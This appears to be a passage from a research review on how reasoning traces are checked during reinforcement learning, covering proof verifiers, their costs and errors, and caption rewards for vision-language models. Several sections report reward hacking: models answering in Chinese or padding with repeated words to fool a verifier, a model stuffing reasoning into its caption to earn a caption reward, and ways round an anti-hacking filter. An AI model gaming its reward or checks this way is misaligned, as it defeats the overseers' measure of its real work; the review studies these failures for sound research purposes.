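The shortlist experiment has a similar weakness. The model wrote 32 proofs of each problem and picked the one it rated highest, and the verifier scored these picks well above the average. Shao and colleagues conclude that the model can reliably tell good proofs from flawed ones. But training had rewarded the model for predicting this verifier's scores, so the result mainly shows that its ratings agree with the verifier's.

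In the three contests, every proof that experts marked as fully correct had passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems the model usually found real faults in its own work. This is encouraging, but the model left only four of the 24 problems unsolved, which is too few to show how often a flawed proof passes all 64 checks.

In a larger test, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*) had DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale grade each of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs for the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench 64 times. The judge is a close relative of DeepSeekMath-V2 and was trained with its dataset and reward method, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Experts had given the proofs 61.9% of the marks. The judge's average was 73.8%, far too high even with 64 attempts. When Yang and colleagues gave a proof zero if any attempt had scored it zero, the total fell to 57.7%, much closer to the experts'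 figure. They chose this rule after analysing the gap, so it may fit other proofs less well.

### What later systems kept and changed

Yang and colleagues' own model, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, keeps most of DeepSeek's search procedure. It has 30 billion parameters, against DeepSeekMath-V2's 685 billion, and was trained partly to imitate about 400,000 proofs and a similar number of checks written by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. With 64 checks per proof, it scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 Olympiad problems. A former gold medallist graded every solution except a geometry proof that used coordinates. The researchers had a model grade that one because they thought its intermediate steps would be hard for a person to verify.

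In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) criticise DeepSeek's training process as expensive, hard to reproduce and dependent on human judgments at several stages. They first train a model with only 4 billion parameters to imitate 7,500 of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, including incorrect ones, and then train it with GRPO. Gemini 3 Pro writes a marking scheme worth seven points for each problem, and a small general-purpose model applies it in place of a specially trained verifier.

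A scheme of this kind might award four points for showing that a sequence is bounded and two for showing that it is periodic. This makes judging easier, but whoever writes the scheme needs a good idea of how the proof should go. DeepSeek's general rubric works for any problem, including unsolved ones.

Kong and colleagues kept meta-verification but tied it to expert notes, using about 2,000 of them for training. On their held-out proofs, the resulting verifier had a balanced F1 (the harmonic mean of the shares of sound proofs passed and flawed proofs caught) of 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 read each proof only once, but the verifier still scored 79.1 when it did the same. However, the verifier had trained on the same experts' labelling standard, while GPT-5.5 had to infer it.

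DeepSeek combined self-verification with Lean. In the most intensive mathematics test in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model writes proofs in prose and discards those that fail its own checks. The remaining proofs guide an agent that writes the formal version, and only a proof that passes a strict formal check counts. This system scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam problems. If the prose checker accepts a bad proof, the agent wastes effort but can't get credit for a false result.

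For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* instead describes using the model in training to score the responses as well, with a rubric for each task. Reinforcement learning improves the model's responses and its scoring together. DeepSeek says this gives robust scores and needs few human annotations. But a model that doesn't recognise a certain mistake may both make it and reward it, and these tasks have no formal proof to expose the error.

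## What checking costs: small models, frontier models and people

DeepSeek's search had a large model read each proof 64 times. A developer who wants similar checks during training has to pay for them on hundreds of thousands of traces, so it matters how small the checking model can be.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, compared six models at checking mathematical proofs. Each model read a proof of an Olympiad-level problem and called it correct or incorrect, without a reference solution or marking scheme. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were frontier models, among the most capable available at the time. The other four were smaller models with openly available weights: GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5 with 35 and 122 billion.

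The proofs came from three collections graded by people: ProofArena, ProofBench and IMO-GradingBench. IMO-GradingBench, introduced in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), has 1,000 proofs of 30 problems, each with an expert's mark from 0 to 7. Naik and colleagues counted a proof as correct only if it scored 7.

Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low reasoning setting. The models differed more in self-consistency, the share of proofs on which a model gives the same verdict three times in a row, with the smaller models up to 25 points behind. An inconsistent verifier can reward a trace on one run and not on the next. But consistency doesn't prove that a verifier is good, since one that passes every proof is perfectly consistent.

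The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. One of the three prompts required a strict step-by-step check, and it lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by up to 27.3 points, more than twice the gap between the best and worst models' averages. Under this prompt, the models rejected many sound proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge reading one step at a time may miss how the proof as a whole resolves an apparent problem.

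### Two ways of missing an error

The small models did worse almost entirely because they accepted more flawed proofs. They passed flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models did, while the two groups' false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. *QEDBENCH* also found leniency in Llama 4 Maverick, which passed 90.2% of university-level proofs, compared with 67.7% for human experts.

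Naik and colleagues describe two failures, with examples from GPT-OSS-120B. In one, the model restated a proof's invalid combination of inequalities and approved it. In the other, the proof left out part of a case analysis, and the model invented the missing justification, then passed the proof as if it had included it. A judge of the pencil problem would make the first mistake by copying out "6 × 8 = 46" and adding "correct". It would make the second by noticing that a trace forgot the returned pencils, correcting for them itself and approving the answer.

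To find out whether small models can notice such errors, the researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search for better prompts. It worked on 140 flawed proofs in which GPT-5 Mini had identified the error with the help of the reference solution, and it produced twelve prompts. In all but three of the proofs (the paper's introduction says five), GPT-OSS-120B found the right error with at least one of them. One prompt exploits the second failure by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed a real repair.

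That test is generous because it allows twelve attempts at each error and uses the same proofs that shaped the prompts. The strictest prompt caught only 108 of the 140 errors. A developer also couldn't simply reject every proof that any of the twelve prompts flags, because some of the prompts rejected over a third of sound proofs.

### Twelve calls and eight votes

A second search therefore looked for a combination that also accepts good proofs. The resulting ensemble makes twelve calls to the same model. Five use one general grading prompt, and seven use specialised prompts that check, for example, whether each theorem's conditions hold or whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem asked. A proof passes if at least eight of the twelve calls accept it, so neither group of calls can pass a proof on its own.

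On ProofBench, the ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, above both frontier models, and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. The search had used a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, and proofs from a different collection, IMO-GradingBench.

"Frontier-level" depends on the comparison, though. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble accepted 14% of flawed proofs, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low setting, but GPT-5.2 with high reasoning accepted 5%.

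The benefit seems to come from the variety of prompts. Repeating the best single prompt twelve times worked less well, even with the voting threshold chosen afterwards to suit it, and merging all the instructions into one long prompt did little better than an ordinary prompt. For some models, more reasoning per call is an alternative to an ensemble. A single call to GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort was at least as accurate as an ensemble of the same model without high reasoning effort.

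The gap between cheap and expensive judges may also depend on what the judge can see. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave judges a reference solution along with each proof. On 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 85.1% of the time, averaged over four runs. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. (Failing every proof would have scored 71.5%.)

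Grayzel suggests that a weak judge has less to work out when it is given the reference solution. The evidence for that is mixed. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) gave eight judges the official solutions. Accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and no change was statistically significant. Reasoning effort could instead explain part of the difference between Grayzel's results and those of Naik and colleagues. Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B at its highest setting, which had raised its agreement from 72% to 84% on an earlier sample, while Naik and colleagues didn't use high effort for the open models in their main comparison.

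### Adjusting how strict a verifier is

Both the prompts and the voting threshold change how readily a verifier rejects solutions. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a way to adjust this strictness inside the model. They call a verifier under-critical when it passes a flawed solution and over-critical when it rejects a sound one.

Their verifier, Qwen3-8B, writes one paragraph about each step of a solution. The researchers suspected that it leans towards a verdict before it writes the paragraph. They looked at its hidden state, the numbers that represent the text so far, at the blank line just before. For flawed solutions that the verifier sometimes caught and sometimes missed, they calculated

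d = (average hidden state before a correct rejection) − (average hidden state before a false acceptance)

Adding a multiple of d at each blank line made the verifier stricter and, at the best setting, cut under-critical mistakes by a third. A vector built the same way from sound solutions cut over-critical mistakes by 56.5%. The verifier's written analysis changed along with its verdict. In one case, it had approved a false simplification of (x − 16 + 100) − 25, but after the adjustment it correctly simplified the expression to x + 59.

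Applying either vector to every solution reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a small probe to estimate from the hidden state whether a solution is correct, and used that estimate to choose between the vectors. On the difficult Hard2Verify benchmark, this method scored an F1 of 33.4, compared with 31.2 for a majority vote over eight readings, which needs seven times as much computing. On ProcessBench, it matched or beat a vote over four readings with about a quarter of the computing.

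These savings apply to a weak verifier, which still located the error in only 21.5% of flawed solutions on Hard2Verify. The method also needs access to the model's internal states, so a developer can't use it on a commercial model that only returns text. And if the probe misclassifies a persuasive but flawed solution as correct, the adjustment makes the verifier more lenient toward a solution it should check strictly.

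### The bill for one training run

A rough estimate shows what these options mean in money. It assumes the following:

- The run has 500 updates, each with 64 problems and 8 responses per problem. That makes 256,000 traces.
- A judge reads every trace, and every call costs the same, with no discounts and no failed calls to repeat.
- One judgement costs 2.5 cents.

The price comes from the audit of Lean benchmarks by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who paid $13.71 for 552 judgements by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking. The task there was to compare a short formal statement with the original problem, at about 1,400 tokens in and 1,400 out. Checking a long trace would probably use more. Grayzel's bills from May 2026 are for actual Olympiad proofs, and they show how much the choice of model matters:

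| Judge | Price per call | One call per trace | 12 calls | 64 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.0016 | $410 | $4,900 | $26,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Lean audit) | $0.025 | $6,400 | $77,000 | $410,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default reasoning | $0.035 | $9,000 | $108,000 | $573,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.162 | $41,000 | $498,000 | $2.7 million |

Twelve calls to GPT-OSS-120B cost about 1.9 cents, roughly half the price of one call to Gemini. At these prices, an ensemble of calls to a small model is affordable throughout training, while having a frontier model read every trace 64 times would be a major expense. Paying for longer reasoning doesn't always help, since Gemini's high setting cost four times as much as its default and agreed with the human graders exactly as often.

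Where an answer key exists, the judge needs to read only the traces with right answers, because a trace with a wrong answer gets no outcome reward anyway. If half the traces have right answers, this halves the cost of judging. Proof problems have no answer key to filter by, so the judge has to read every trace.

People cost far more. For *QEDBENCH*, 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours on more than 1,300 proofs, or roughly 45 minutes per proof, including second opinions. None of these studies reports what graders earn. At an assumed $50 an hour, one proof costs $37.50, and grading all 256,000 traces at the same pace would take 192,000 hours and cost $9.6 million.

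Faster grading is possible. The 13 judges of *The Open Proof Corpus* graded 5,062 proofs in four weeks, an average of at most about 25 minutes per proof if they all worked full time. At that rate, the total cost would still be over $5 million.

### What the verifier's mistakes cost

A check that is cheap to run may still be expensive if it is often wrong. Suppose 1,000 traces reach the right answer and 16% of them are flawed, as in the physics study. Suppose also that a verifier catches 85% of flawed traces and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, which is close to what the GPT-OSS-120B ensemble achieved on IMO-GradingBench. It would catch 136 of the 160 flawed traces, miss the other 24, and reject 84 of the 840 sound ones.

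The results change with the share of flawed traces, even though the verifier stays the same:

| Flawed traces per 1,000 | Flawed traces passed | Sound traces rejected | Flawed share of what passes | Sound share of what it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 75 | 50 | 14% | 11% |
| 160 | 24 | 84 | 3% | 38% |
| 20 | 3 | 98 | 0.3% | 85% |

As a model improves, fewer of its traces are flawed, so a larger share of the flaws the verifier reports are false alarms. In GRPO, these false alarms also discourage sound reasoning.

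The 85% may also be optimistic, because errors behind right answers are hard to see. Without an answer key, the checkers in the physics study caught only about half of the flawed traces that reached right answers, and passed about two-thirds of the sound ones. At those rates, checkers would pass 77 of the 160 flawed traces and reject about 290 sound ones. Flawed traces would make up 12% of those that passed, compared with 16% before checking.

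*Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a formula for the effect on training. If a verifier accepts flawed traces at a rate a and rejects sound ones at a rate b, a sound trace earns 1 − b on average and a flawed one earns a. The difference, which is what GRPO learns from, is

J = 1 − a − b

J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that guesses. The verifier above has a J of 0.75, and the physics checkers had about 0.18 on traces with right answers. J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the Pennsylvania study's range of 76.6% to 87.7% corresponds to a J of 0.53 to 0.75. The most accurate judge would therefore give about 40% more signal than the least accurate one.

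This treats the verifier's mistakes as random. Random mistakes weaken the signal but don't change its direction, so more training can compensate. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) stresses that real verifiers make systematic mistakes, and that the pattern of these mistakes can matter more than their rate. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) calls a false acceptance that recurs every time "a standing reward for a specific wrong program". That paper is about code that passes weak tests, but a verifier that always fills in the same gap in a proof would likewise reward proofs with that gap.

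Systematic false alarms can do less harm when a model is able to get round them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), researchers trained models with a verifier that rejected every answer in English, even correct ones, so the false-alarm rate began close to 100%. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, an OLMo model learned to fool the language detector with repeated words, and both then improved at the actual task. The verifier had delayed learning and taught each model a strange habit. If it had rejected every answer in some area of mathematics instead, the models would have had no way round it and could have learned nothing in that area.

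The evidence doesn't settle whether false acceptances are always worse than false rejections. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that a small verifier that seldom rejected correct code but often accepted wrong code gave poor training rewards. It also cautions that one training run per verifier isn't enough to separate the effects of the two errors.

Developers who want fewer false acceptances can require several judges to agree. On all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, a majority vote of Grayzel's three cheap models accepted about 16% of the proofs that people had failed and rejected 9% of those they had passed. Requiring all three to accept cut false acceptances to 7% but raised false rejections to 22%. Gemma-4-31B was the worst of the three on this benchmark but the best on ProofBench, so developers should test judges on traces from the training run itself.

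### Where to use people

People can read enough traces to measure how well a verifier works, even though they can't read them all. Suppose experts check a random sample of 300 traces with right answers, which would take 225 hours and cost about $11,000 under the assumptions above. If 16% are flawed, they can estimate that share to within about 4 points. But their estimate of the share of flawed traces the verifier catches could be off by 10 points, because the sample contains only 48 flawed traces.

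False acceptances are the hardest to find. If 3% of accepted traces are flawed, an expert who spends 75 hours reading 100 of them will come across about three.

Planting errors in correct solutions is a cheaper way to get test cases. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) added errors to correct solutions so that each should lose particular marks, then had a model do the same at scale. In an audit of 50 of the model's altered proofs, its intended mark was within one point of the experts' mark 83% of the time. However, a verifier may be better or worse at spotting planted errors than the ones models make naturally.

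Another option is to send people only the doubtful cases. ActPRM, a method for training process reward models, uses an expensive label only when its automatic signals are uncertain. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes the labellers as people, while Zhou and colleagues describe a language model in that role. Either way, fewer cases need the expensive label. With the twelve-call ensemble, a natural rule would be to send people the proofs that get, say, six to nine votes.

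Sending even a small share of traces to experts is expensive. Reviewing 1% of the 256,000 traces would take experts 1,920 hours and cost $96,000, more than twelve times the cost of checking every trace automatically at 2.5 cents each. An RL update also can't easily wait 45 minutes for a verdict. The experts' labels are therefore probably more useful for retraining the verifier between runs than for rewarding the current model.

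The escalation rule determines which of the verifier's mistakes people can correct. If people review every trace the verifier rejects in the example above, they read 220 traces per 1,000 and recover the 84 sound ones, but they never see the 24 flawed traces that passed. Escalating split votes would show them some of those, but not the ones that all twelve calls accept. A developer who escalates doubtful cases should still have people read a random sample of the rest.

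### Judging work beyond one's own ability

All this treats the expert as the final authority. On Olympiad problems that is reasonable but not exact. *The Open Proof Corpus* relied on people who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or nearly qualified for it. When two of them graded the same proof, they agreed on whether it was correct 90.4% of the time. If each is wrong at a rate p, independently of the other, then

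0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives a p of about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Two judges can also overlook the same error, which would count as agreement, so the true rate may be higher. GPT-5's verdicts matched the human labels 89.3% of the time, about as often as the people matched each other.

Partial marks are harder to assign. The two experts in Ospanov and colleagues' study gave the same mark out of seven on 58% of 48 solutions and came within one point on 85%. They still agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models agreed with the human marks.

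A more fundamental objection is that people can't judge work beyond their own ability, so their labels will become worthless as models overtake them. This objection has some merit. The judges of *The Open Proof Corpus* could decline proofs they found too complex or outside their expertise, and the organisers gave undergraduate problems only to qualified judges. Models show a similar weakness. Zhou and colleagues cite several studies in which weaker verifiers overrated stronger models' solutions.

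Checking often takes less ability than solving. Someone who could never find the six prime factors of a 32-digit number can multiply them to confirm the answer. A model can also narrow down what a person has to check. After its judges had graded several hundred proofs, *The Open Proof Corpus* began giving them o4-mini's list of possible problems in each proof, without a verdict. The judges said the lists made them faster and better at finding errors, and they didn't start agreeing with o4-mini significantly more often. Such a list helps only with errors the model suspects, so the person still has to find any others unaided.

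Time and the number of specialists probably limit the checking of proofs more than ability does. A reader can look up the conditions of an unfamiliar theorem, but not in 25 minutes for each of thousands of proofs. In the FirstProof challenge, where AI systems attempted ten research problems, the organisers appointed expert referees to grade the submissions. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes one of the systems, which spent about $350 per problem on model calls. The system also appeared to solve another open problem, which one of the paper's authors had supplied, so the team sent that solution to three outside experts in the area. They judged the result new and the argument "likely correct". Verifying most of the proof took further work by the author and the experts together.

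## Visionary-R1: rewarding the image description inside a trace

A checker can judge a written proof from the text alone, but when a problem includes an image, the trace also contains claims about the image that the checker can't verify from the text. For example, a model can misread a chart and then reason flawlessly from the misreading.

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder converts the image into a form that a language model can process, and the language model writes the trace. The language model may describe the image wrongly, leave out the part that matters, or ignore the image and answer from the wording of the question.

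Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, give an example with a stem-and-leaf plot, which splits each number into its tens digit (the stem) and its units digit (the leaf). This one lists the number of boxes in each of a company's shipments:

| Stem | Leaves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4, 9 |
| 4 | 1, 9 |
| 5 | 0, 3, 9 |
| 6 | 4, 8 |

The question asks how many shipments had exactly 56 boxes. The answer is 0, because the row for 5 contains only 50, 53 and 59. Three differently trained versions of one model responded as follows:

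| Training | Description of the plot | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for answer and format | None | Only that it needs to look for 56 | 1 |
| The same, with a required description | Explains stems and leaves but gives no data | Row 5 has no leaf 6 | 0 |
| The same, with a reward for the description | Lists all 11 numbers correctly | 56 isn't in the list | 0 |

The second trace is correct, but a reader without the plot cannot check its claim about row 5. The third trace lists the data, though only someone with the plot can confirm that the list is accurate.

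A model can also misread an image and still answer correctly. In a geometry problem from *Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a model reasons about a right triangle OAE that isn't in the figure and gets the right answer. After training with rewards for right answers, the model refers to a line RG that doesn't exist either, and again answers correctly.

### Learning from questions without their images

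An outcome reward can improve a vision-language model without teaching it much about images. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems and varied the visual input given with each question. They then tested each resulting model with the real images.

| Shown with each training question | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|
| No training | 17.5% |
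| Real image | 41.3% |
| Text derived from the image | 34.6% |
| Nothing | 31.2% |
| Blank grey image | 30.0% |

Training on blank images produced about half the gain of training on real ones, and nearly four-fifths in a 7B model. The proportion was similar on questions where the untrained 3B model had already given a readable answer, so better formatting doesn't explain the gain from blank images. The trained models still used images during the test, and without images they did little better than the untrained model.

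Accuracy can even rise while a model gets worse at reading the image. In two longer runs with real images, the 3B model's accuracy on the geometry test rose to about 44%, while its score for reading the coordinates of named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%. The 7B model improved slightly at reading coordinates in a shorter run, so the loss isn't inevitable.

Xiao and colleagues found no significant change in perception after training on answers alone. But they compared only 50 problems, too few to rule out a moderate improvement.

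### A reward for useful captions

Visionary-R1 (May 2025) must describe the image before it reasons. Each response contains a caption, then the reasoning, then the answer, each in its own tags. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) offers a possible reason for this order. It measured how well Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged claims about an image at several points in its reasoning. The scores fell towards random guessing as the trace went on, so a description written early may be more accurate than one written late.

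As the second stem-and-leaf response shows, a required caption can still be nearly empty. Xia and colleagues therefore give the caption and the question, without the image, to the model's own language component. If it answers correctly, the caption earns a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. The total is

R = answer reward + format reward + 0.1 × caption reward

This resembles the sufficiency measure of Yu and colleagues, but it tests only the caption and compares the reply with the answer key.

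GRPO can magnify the caption reward's small weight of 0.1. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct and well formatted, and four have useful captions. Those four score 2.1 and the others score 2.0. The mean is 2.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A weight of 0.01 would give the same advantages. Without the caption reward, all eight would score 2 and the model would learn nothing from them.

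The caption matters much less when the answers differ. If half the responses are right, and half of each kind have useful captions, the advantages are:

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, useful caption | 2.1 | +1.09 |
| Right answer, poor caption | 2.0 | +0.90 |
| Wrong answer, useful caption | 1.1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong answer, poor caption | 1.0 | −1.09 |

The caption reward therefore has the most influence on questions the model has already mastered, and wrongly withholding it does the most damage there too. If seven of eight correct responses earn the caption reward and the language component fails to use the eighth caption, the eighth response gets an advantage of −2.65, even if its caption and reasoning are sound.

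Such failures are likely. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, had a text-only model answer questions from captions. It got 66.1% right with a 3B model's captions and 75.3% with a 72B model's. Better captions helped, but some of the remaining failures probably came from the model that read them.

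*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same check but normalises the answer and caption rewards separately, so the caption's influence no longer depends on how many answers in the group are right. The check adds fairly little training time because the model tests its own captions. Twenty training steps on a 7B model took about 13 hours, compared with 10.5 for ordinary GRPO.

### Two failures in training

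GRPO usually includes a penalty, called the KL penalty, for moving too far from the original model. Xia and colleagues found that the weight of this penalty strongly affected Visionary-R1.

The model collapsed when the penalty for moving away from its starting point had a fixed weight of 0.04, a common choice. Its responses became extremely long at around 700 steps, and the format and caption rewards fell sharply as the text turned into nonsense. This is surprising because a strong penalty should keep the model close to its starting point.

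With a weight of 0.008, the model wrote a short piece of reasoning where the caption belonged and left the reasoning section empty. This can earn the caption reward even if the text doesn't describe the image, because a language model can easily answer a question when the "caption" contains the solution.

Xia and colleagues' main solution was to start with a weight of 0.04 and lower it to zero along a cosine curve. They also added a filter against reasoning in the caption. They prompt the language component to look for answers, explanations or conclusions, including words such as "because" and "therefore", and to reply "Hacking Sample" if it finds any. That reply doesn't match the answer key, so the caption gets no reward.

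The filter depends on a small model following these instructions, and Xia and colleagues don't report how often the filter worked. A model can also get around it by phrasing an answer as a description. For example, "The plot shows no shipment with 56 boxes" contains no explanation, but it reveals the answer.

### Results for a 3B model

To test the parts of the method separately, Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and tested it on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical problems with images. The untrained model scored 61.5.

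| Training method | KL weight | MathVista score |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fixed at 0.04 | 59.0 |
| GRPO | Cosine | 59.6 |
| GRPO with captions | Not stated | 62.6 |
| GRPO with captions and caption reward | Fixed at 0.04 | 60.9 |
| GRPO with captions and caption reward | Cosine | 64.6 |

The separate effect of the reward is uncertain. In the paper's main comparison, the MathVista score rises from 59.0 to 62.6 with the caption format and to 64.6 when the reward is added, but the first and last runs used different KL schedules. The format and reward together added 5.0 points when both runs used the cosine schedule, and only 1.9 when both used the fixed weight. The reward's apparent gain of 2.0 points amounts to 20 questions on MathVista's 1,000-question test set, and the paper reports no repeat runs.

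The full model trained on 272,600 questions from 11 datasets:

| Model | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 3B model | 61.5 | 19.1 | 52.4 | 82.1 |
| GRPO | 61.8 | 20.3 | 54.3 | 78.6 |
| Visionary-R1 | 69.4 | 24.7 | 66.5 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4o | 63.8 | 31.2 | 65.1 | 84.3 |

These were strong results for a 3B model in early 2025, although the paper's claim to have beaten GPT-4o on MMBench doesn't match its own figures. The improvement didn't carry over to every test. On seven benchmarks chosen by Li and colleagues, Visionary-R1 averaged 33.9, slightly below the base model's 35.5. Their own method averaged 48.8 with the same base model, but answer-only training on their data already reached 47.1.

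### What a useful caption can get wrong

The caption reward depends on whether a caption leads to the right answer, not on whether the caption is accurate. If the model misread 53 as 52 in the stem-and-leaf plot, the caption would still show that no shipment had 56 boxes and would receive the full reward. Asking several questions about each caption would check more of its details.

Xia and colleagues' evidence consists of answer accuracy and selected outputs. The May 2025 version of the paper has no separate score for whether the captions were true, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better perception.

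Two of the selected outputs show that reasoning can go wrong after a good caption. In one, the model has to name the top predator in a food web. Its caption correctly explains that arrows point from prey to predator. In its reasoning, the model then looks for an animal with no arrows pointing to it, notes that arrows do point to the birds, and still chooses the birds, the correct answer.

The other output concerns a chart in which online sales rise from 17.5% of retail sales in 2013 to 23.2% in 2018. Asked for the predicted increase, the model reads both figures correctly and answers 23.2. The answer key also gives 23.2, but the increase is 5.7 percentage points.

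Li and colleagues measured how often a right answer follows an inadequate description. They gave each description and question to Gemini 2.5 Flash and counted the cases where Gemini failed but the original model answered correctly. For their 7B model, these cases averaged 8.7% of all questions across the seven benchmarks, or roughly a sixth of the model's right answers. The rate was also 8.7% without the caption reward. The paper gives averages of 9.8% and 10.1%, which don't match the simple means of its benchmark figures. For the 3B model, the reward lowered the simple mean from 9.1% to 8.4%. An inadequate description may be incomplete rather than false, so these rates don't measure misreading directly.

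### Checking statements about the image

People can compare a trace with the image, as Kanade and Ganu (2025) did in *Do You See Me* for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solutions to 150 visual puzzles from IQ tests. The model answered about 62 correctly. Of those solutions, 18 (29.0%) contained a perception error, and only 34 had no error of any kind. Flawed traces with correct answers were much more common than in the physics study, but the model was older and the puzzles depended on fine visual detail.

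Newer models also misread images. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes step-by-step labels for 44 traces with wrong answers, 42 of which contain a visual misinterpretation. In some cases the language model may receive the right information but fail to use it. A simple probe of the vision encoder's output in Qwen3.5-27B recovered the exact count for 61.7% of test objects, while the full model gave the right count for 3.0%.

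Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) automated the comparison in *Journey Before Destination* by using Claude 4 Sonnet as a judge. It separated statements about the image from inferences, then checked each statement about the image against the image itself. They call the result "visual faithfulness", but it measures whether the statements are true, not whether they influenced the answer. The judge was very good at separating the two kinds of statement, but its agreement with people about which descriptions were accurate was only moderate, with a correlation of 0.69.

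Uppaal and colleagues then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to flag false descriptions so that a 7B model could rewrite them. On the MMVP benchmark, the share of false descriptions fell from 8.4% to 1.7%, and answer accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B flagged the errors instead, the share fell to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%. MMVP has only 300 questions, so both changes in accuracy could be due to chance. The 1.7% may also be too low, because Claude 4 Sonnet measured it and the two Claude models almost always agreed.

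Xiao and colleagues built a similar check into training. They took traces with correct answers from a stronger model and extracted facts about each image, such as "GE = 10". A manual check found that 96% of these facts were accurate. During training, a judge model checks which of the facts appear correctly in the response, and the reward includes the fraction that do. This rewards accurate perception more directly than Visionary-R1 does, but the formula doesn't penalize additional false claims. A response that states every listed fact but also describes a triangle that isn't in the image could still get the full perception reward.

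Rollout labels can miss a misread image if the model still tends to reach the right answer afterwards. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a verifier for visual problems on the results of 16 continuations from each step. The verifier predicts the chance of reaching the right answer and how far to trust that prediction. It beat an ordinary verifier by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average at choosing among solutions, but was no better at finding faulty steps on VisualProcessBench, a benchmark built for that purpose.

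Ye and colleagues change the image instead of using a judge. One of their plots has eight labelled points, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest one. That point is at (−1, −1) in the first version and at (6, −1) in the second. A model gets credit for the pair only if it answers −1 and then 6, so it can't get credit by giving a fixed answer based on the question's wording.

Training on such plots, with ordinary rewards for answer and format, raised a 7B model's accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5% on plots with more points than it had seen in training. Training on blank images gave essentially no improvement. In another experiment, each training prompt included a caption that contained the answer. The model still received nearly full reward, but it gained only 12.0 points when later tested with images alone, compared with 32.3 after the same amount of training without captions.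 Visionary-R1 has to write its own captions, so it isn't given this particular shortcut.

The method works because a program draws each plot and records every coordinate. Photographs have no such record. Even on the plots, the test checks only the final answers, so a model could pass it and still describe the other points wrongly.

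## CapRL: why caption quality is hard to measure independently

Visionary-R1 rewards the description inside a trace if a language model can use it to answer one question. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to models that only write captions, and can use several questions per image. Its captions score much higher on the paper's main caption test, but that test also consists of answering questions from captions. It is much less clear whether the captions became more accurate.

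A good caption is true, complete and relevant. Suppose a photo shows a dog leaping for a red frisbee on a beach while two people watch, and suppose it contains 20 facts worth mentioning. A model writes: "Two people on a beach watch a red frisbee. A lighthouse stands behind them, a sailboat passes, one person holds an umbrella, and a sign forbids swimming." The beach, the red frisbee and the two people are real, and the other four details are invented. With the definitions that Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give in *CCCaption*, this caption scores:

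completeness = true facts in the caption / facts in the image = 3/20 = 0.15

correctness = true facts in the caption / all claims in the caption = 3/7 = 0.43

Relevance has no such formula because it depends on the reader. Most people would want to hear about the dog first, but someone who only needs to count the people wouldn't need it mentioned. Nobody can list every fact in a real photo, so any practical measure has to estimate completeness indirectly.

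### Four kinds of caption measure

Older measures compare a caption with a human-written reference text. BLEU counts the word sequences the two texts share, and CIDEr gives more weight to sequences that are rare in other captions. Changing "red frisbee" to "blue frisbee" makes a caption false but barely lowers the overlap. The caption would also lose credit for saying "a scarlet disc", even though that is accurate. The problem is worse for long captions because there are many more good ways to write them.

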